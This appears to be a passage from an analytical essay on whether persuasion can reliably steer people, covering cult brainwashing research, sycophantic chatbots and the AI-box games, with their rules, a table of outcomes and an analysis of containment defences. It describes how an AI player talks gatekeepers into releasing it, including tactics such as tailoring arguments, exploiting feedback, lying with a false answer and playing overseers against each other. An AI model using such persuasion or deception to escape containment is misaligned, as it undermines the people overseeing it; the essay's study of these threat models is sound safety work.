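In 1983, the American Psychological Association asked Singer, a leading theorist of coercive persuasion, to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The task force finished its report in 1986, arguing that cults used such methods to recruit and control members. In May 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association (1987) refused to accept the report because it lacked "scientific rigor". One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, objected that the task force had drawn strong conclusions from anecdotes and weak studies, which had problems such as self-selection.

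The board rejected the report but said it lacked enough information to take a position on the theory of coercive persuasion. Singer and Ofshe later sued the association, describing the decision as a rejection of the theory, although the board had left that question open. They lost the case.

Self-selection can make a group look more powerful than it is. People who agree to spend a weekend with a religious movement differ from people who refuse, and those who stay differ from those who leave. If 40 of 1,000 workshop guests remain, a visitor will see 40 devoted members whether the workshops transformed them or they already wanted such a life. Studies of former members have a similar problem, because people who seek help or speak to newspapers are likely to have had worse experiences than those who left quietly.

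Some sceptics also object to how the brainwashing theory frames the argument. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, says that the theory "medicalizes" a conflict over unpopular religions by turning it into a question about whether members can think for themselves.

Defenders of the theory reply that brainwashing can hold some people even if most leave. The sociologist Stephen Kent describes it as a way to keep members rather than recruit them. Barker's figures are evidence against this as a general rule, because most joiners soon left, but those joiners were free to go.

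The Peoples Temple is a harder case for sceptics. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, its remote settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison. The leaders controlled news, food and the means of leaving. But the members who had moved there were already among the most committed, about a third of the dead were children, and armed guards were present. Jonestown is strong evidence that a closed group can reach terrible extremes, but poor evidence of what would happen to a randomly chosen person.

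Greil and Rudy conclude in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* that only emotional bonds with a religious group's members and intensive interaction with them seem indispensable for conversion. Both take time, but neither requires predicting what the individual will do. Lifton thought outside pressure works by activating a person's own impulses to change, and achieves little without them. A group doesn't have to know in advance who has these impulses if it can let people without them leave.

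### What an AI could control

These groups changed some people profoundly without predicting them, which supports the feedback reply. But they are much weaker evidence that this kind of influence is reliable or fast. Thought reform in prison took weeks or months of round-the-clock pressure, and some prisoners spent three to five years in captivity. An AI that sends the official one message a day gets at most five readings of the official's reactions by Friday, and the official can talk to colleagues between messages. The official also doesn't depend on the AI for food, company or status, so the AI's approval matters little to them.

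An AI may have more influence over someone who already spends hours alone with it. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) compares some chatbots with religious recruiters because they persuaded users that user and chatbot shared a secret mission other people would not understand. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long exchanges with chatbots left users highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The paper's mathematical model suggests that a chatbot's tendency to agree could cause this even in a perfectly rational user. A chatbot can agree with a user without predicting them, but agreeing does not steer them towards a goal the chatbot has chosen. Isolation may make people more vulnerable. *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study in which people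 who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few human contacts. Unhappy people may confide more, so this does not show that the chatbots harmed them or cut them off from others. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found no adequate evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Unlike a prison, a chatbot can't stop its user from telephoning a friend, so its influence depends partly on whether the user has friends to call.

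## What the AI-box games show

In an AI-box game, one player acts as a superintelligent AI confined to a computer. The other, the gatekeeper, has usually resolved in advance to keep it there and agrees not to call a friend. The two exchange text messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky devised the game to support the strong steerability claim, and a few people playing the AI have persuaded the gatekeeper to release them.

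### Origin and rules

In the early 2000s, some members of a mailing list about advanced AI proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware until its makers were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade someone to release it. Others answered that they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would change their minds. In a July 2002 email, Yudkowsky said the point of the AI-box game was to show that they were wrong.

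The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Afterwards, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players:

- The AI player may lie and make any offer or threat within the story, but may not use real money or real threats to influence the gatekeeper.
- A release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
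- The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including by refusing to give reasons or dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides how events in the story turn out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that it has supplied one.
- The gatekeeper has sole power over the release and may not consult real friends.
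- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that readers could not look at a transcript and decide that the same approach wouldn't have worked on them. This concern is reasonable, because a different approach might have worked on those readers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in.

### The published record

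Yudkowsky won the first two games, and before October 2008 played three more for much larger sums, winning one and losing two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, reported a first win as the AI and a win as gatekeeper. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), pinkgothic published the transcript of a win. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch described releasing a housemate called Ra.

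| AI player | Date | Money riding on the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | July 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | By October 2008 | Probably over $1,000 in each of three games | Released once, then kept in twice |
| Tuxedage | January 2013 | Not reported | Kept in |
| Fjoelsvider (against Tuxedage) | By September 2013 | Not reported | Kept in |
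| Tuxedage | By September 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | September 2013 | $750 in each of two games | Kept in twice |
| Tuxedage | By the end of 2013 | Not reported | Released |
| pinkgothic | 2015 | Not reported | Released |
| Ra | Early 2024 | None | Released |

The AI player got out in 7 of these 13 games, but this is a poor estimate of how often the AI wins, because a gatekeeper who just refuses for two hours has little to write about. One commenter on Datawitch's report had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and suspected that others had done the same. Another had won "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that a great many games had been played and that wins for the AI were the exception.

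Suppose AI players win 10 of every 100 games, and every win gets written up but only one loss in ten does. Readers would then see 10 wins and 9 losses, an apparent success rate of 53%, close to the rate in the table.

### Money and motive

Eight of the games had reported monetary stakes. The AI player won all three games played for $40 or less and one of the five played for $750 or more. If the four wins were distributed randomly among the eight games, the AI player would have won all three low-stakes games only about 7% of the time. This suggests that gatekeepers resist better when they have more to lose, but selective reporting could also explain the pattern.

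Larger sums also changed who played. Yudkowsky's first two opponents said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but the later ones, who offered thousands of dollars, seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage chose his two opponents of September 2013 because they had bid the most. One of them, Alexei, also negotiated a rule that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the story, which the AI player normally decides.

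Carl Shulman, who released Yudkowsky in the first of the expensive games, had decided beforehand not to care about the money and wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He later doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a strong reason outside the game to win. A real gatekeeper would have such a reason, since a mistake could be catastrophic. But a real AI might be able to supply a working cure for a disease, which a player can only pretend to do.

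Several commenters on Datawitch's report offered to bet on themselves as gatekeepers. One would risk $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, which favours any player with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of winning. A second made a similar offer. Someone in the thread declined to bet because they expected to lose. The offers show that these commenters were confident, but gatekeepers who lost had been confident too.

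### What a release is evidence of

The games do refute Yudkowsky's target, the argument that people who can't imagine being persuaded won't be. Before the 2015 game, the gatekeeper put the chance of releasing the AI at 0%. Datawitch at first dismissed playing because losing seemed impossible. Both were wrong about what they would do. Alexei won but came close to losing, and concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded.

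One genuine release is enough to show that firm resolve doesn't always protect people. It supports the weak steerability claim better than the strong one, because some gatekeepers held out. The games the AI players lost don't refute the strong claim, though, since those players were only human. Datawitch argues that a superintelligence would have other advantages too, such as months of contact instead of hours. But the human players had an advantage that a real AI would lack, because their gatekeepers knew that giving in would release nothing.

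That difference could explain some of the wins. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might want the public to hear that the AI got out, and one commenter on Datawitch's report suggested that this is why some gatekeepers give in. Another pointed out that secrecy means nobody can rule out private deals. Outsiders read the logs of Tuxedage's first win and one of the losses and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Someone reading a log can confirm that nobody offered a bribe in the chat, but can't tell from it why the gatekeeper gave in.

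The 2015 game is the only win in the table with a public transcript. A colleague who reviewed it accepted the win as legitimate, but thought the agreed backstory, which described the AI's builders as competent, might have made the gatekeeper a little more trusting. One reader said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted, but still found the transcript convincing evidence that *someone* would release a real AI.

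*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* finds the games' results suspect because Yudkowsky persuaded about half of the gatekeepers but would be very unlikely to talk a prison guard into opening a cell within a few hours. Unlike a gatekeeper, a guard can walk away from the conversation, answers to a supervisor, and would probably lose the job for letting a prisoner go, so the comparison doesn't show that the players cheated. It is good evidence that success in the game doesn't carry over to jobs with those protections, most of which the energy official has.

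A gatekeeper may also agree only briefly. When another forum member asked whether SoundLogic, who released Tuxedage, still stood by the decision, SoundLogic said no, "after a fair bit of thought". A real AI would need the gatekeeper to agree for only a minute.

Yudkowsky calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description.

### Whether the winners knew their opponents

In July 2002, Colin Hales objected that an AI able to understand its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. The objection assumes that the AI would have to understand that particular jailer. The players' reports give some idea of how well the winners understood their opponents.

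Some winners knew their opponents. Ra lived with Datawitch, who wrote that Ra "knows me well". The 2015 players had role-played together for years. Tuxedage had advised people never to play against a friend, partly because a friend can tailor arguments better.

But knowing the opponent beforehand didn't guarantee a win. Tuxedage already knew Alexei, counted on this as an advantage, and, before the rule change, estimated a 90% chance of winning, but lost. Afterward, Tuxedage described misreading Alexei's personality as the greatest mistake, and noted that Alexei had also been familiar with Tuxedage's methods. Tuxedage also lost the other September game, after estimating an 85% chance of winning.

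The 2015 win is the best evidence that a player can succeed without an accurate forecast. The winner expected to lose. The winner had personal information about the gatekeeper ready as a last resort but never used it, and many of the prepared arguments never came up because the gatekeeper set the pace for most of the session. Several times the winner feared the game was lost at moments that later seemed harmless or even helpful. These mistakes are also a problem for the feedback reply. The gatekeeper's messages gave the AI player dozens of chances to judge how the conversation was going, but the player often misread them and won anyway. A general idea that happened to suit this gatekeeper may have mattered more than either forecasting or careful adjustment.

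Tuxedage relied heavily on prepared material, but also thought that no single approach works on everyone and that the AI player has to find out what affects a particular opponent. The second September game shows how finding this out can fail. The gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, guessed how Tuxedage would proceed, and used deception to make the wrong approaches look promising. Tuxedage adjusted to this false feedback, noticed the deception only halfway through, and never fully recovered.

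Continued contact seems to have mattered more clearly. In both wins whose length the players reported, the gatekeeper stayed longer than the rules required. The 2015 gatekeeper gave in after 2 hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed end, and hadn't looked at the clock. Datawitch gave in after about four hours. Either could have won by stopping at the deadline. Alexei had to leave when the time was up, and Tuxedage thought a longer session might have ended differently, though nobody can check that.

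### A game with one message

In a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky described a harder version of the game in which the gatekeeper can end it at any time by typing that the AI is destroyed, and has told friends of their plan to do so as soon as it starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence to send immediately but may not get to send another. Yudkowsky had never played this version but claimed a "decent chance" of winning it, given a large enough stake and an opponent who believed that a superhuman AI could be kept in a box. Shulman expected a low success rate.

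In this version of the game, the AI player can't repeatedly observe the gatekeeper's reactions and adjust to them, so any advantage must come from what the player already knew about people in general or about this gatekeeper.

One commenter estimated that the chat software would limit the sentence to about the length of four tweets, and argued that this might be too short for superintelligence to help much. The commenter reasoned that some length must be too short, because no single character could persuade anyone of anything. But four tweets come to roughly 100 words, enough for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages counted earlier.

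Yudkowsky's version isn't quite a one-shot game, because the gatekeeper may choose to read on. If the opening sentence has a 20% chance of keeping the gatekeeper in the conversation, and the AI then has a 30% chance of getting out, its overall chance is 6%. A better forecast could raise the first chance, while feedback could raise only the second. Nobody seems to have reported playing this version, so no results show how large either chance would be.

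### Narrowing the channel

A real box doesn't have to allow the AI a two-hour chat. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case of a "leakproof" system, in which the AI lives in a simulated world and no information gets out. He concluded that a perfect seal would defeat the purpose, because people can't learn anything from the AI without letting information out. A commenter on *the hardcore ai box experiment*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that sealing an AI in is easy and the hard part is getting useful information from it safely.

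In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, because its answers could influence the people who read them.

If there are roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages, choosing one conveys about 1,300 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit, so an AI limited to such answers would need about 1,300 of them to convey as much, and the questioner would choose every question. Such an AI could hardly argue for anything, but it could still lie. A single false "yes" when asked whether a grid connection is safe might be enough to get the waiver signed. Narrowing the channel therefore protects people better against persuasion than against a false answer they can't check.

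Developers haven't isolated their AI systems the way the games do. Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. A commenter on Datawitch's report replied that the games still matter, because people at these companies read a model's output before deciding whether to release the model, and may wrongly think they can't be fooled.

### Waiting and asking someone else

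The rules of the game forbid the most ordinary defence, which is to take time and consult other people. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The gatekeeper may mention advice from imaginary friends, but can't call a real one. The 2015 winner thought that the losing gatekeeper would do well in reality, with time to "step away, breathe, and consult with other people".

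Even pretend delays can help the gatekeeper. In another game on LessWrong, the gatekeeper kept replying that a proposal was against the law or that someone else would have to approve it. The AI player lost, and said it was like dealing with a bureaucracy and made everything take three times as long.

Real delays do more, because they slow down the feedback. At one exchange every two minutes, a two-hour game gives the AI player 60 replies to learn from. At one exchange a day, getting 60 replies would take two months, and the gatekeeper would spend the time between messages with people the AI can't hear. Each message would have to remain persuasive after a night's thought, and the AI would learn little about how the gatekeeper's reaction had changed.

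Consulting colleagues can also force the AI to persuade several people, which lowers its chance of success, as in the earlier example of five officials who must all approve the waiver. However, one LessWrong commenter argued that an AI could play gatekeepers off against each other. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee but had no time to run them, and none of the wins in the table was against a committee.

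These defences have drawbacks, since an AI that people consult once a day is much less useful than one that answers at once. They also fail when the decision can't wait.
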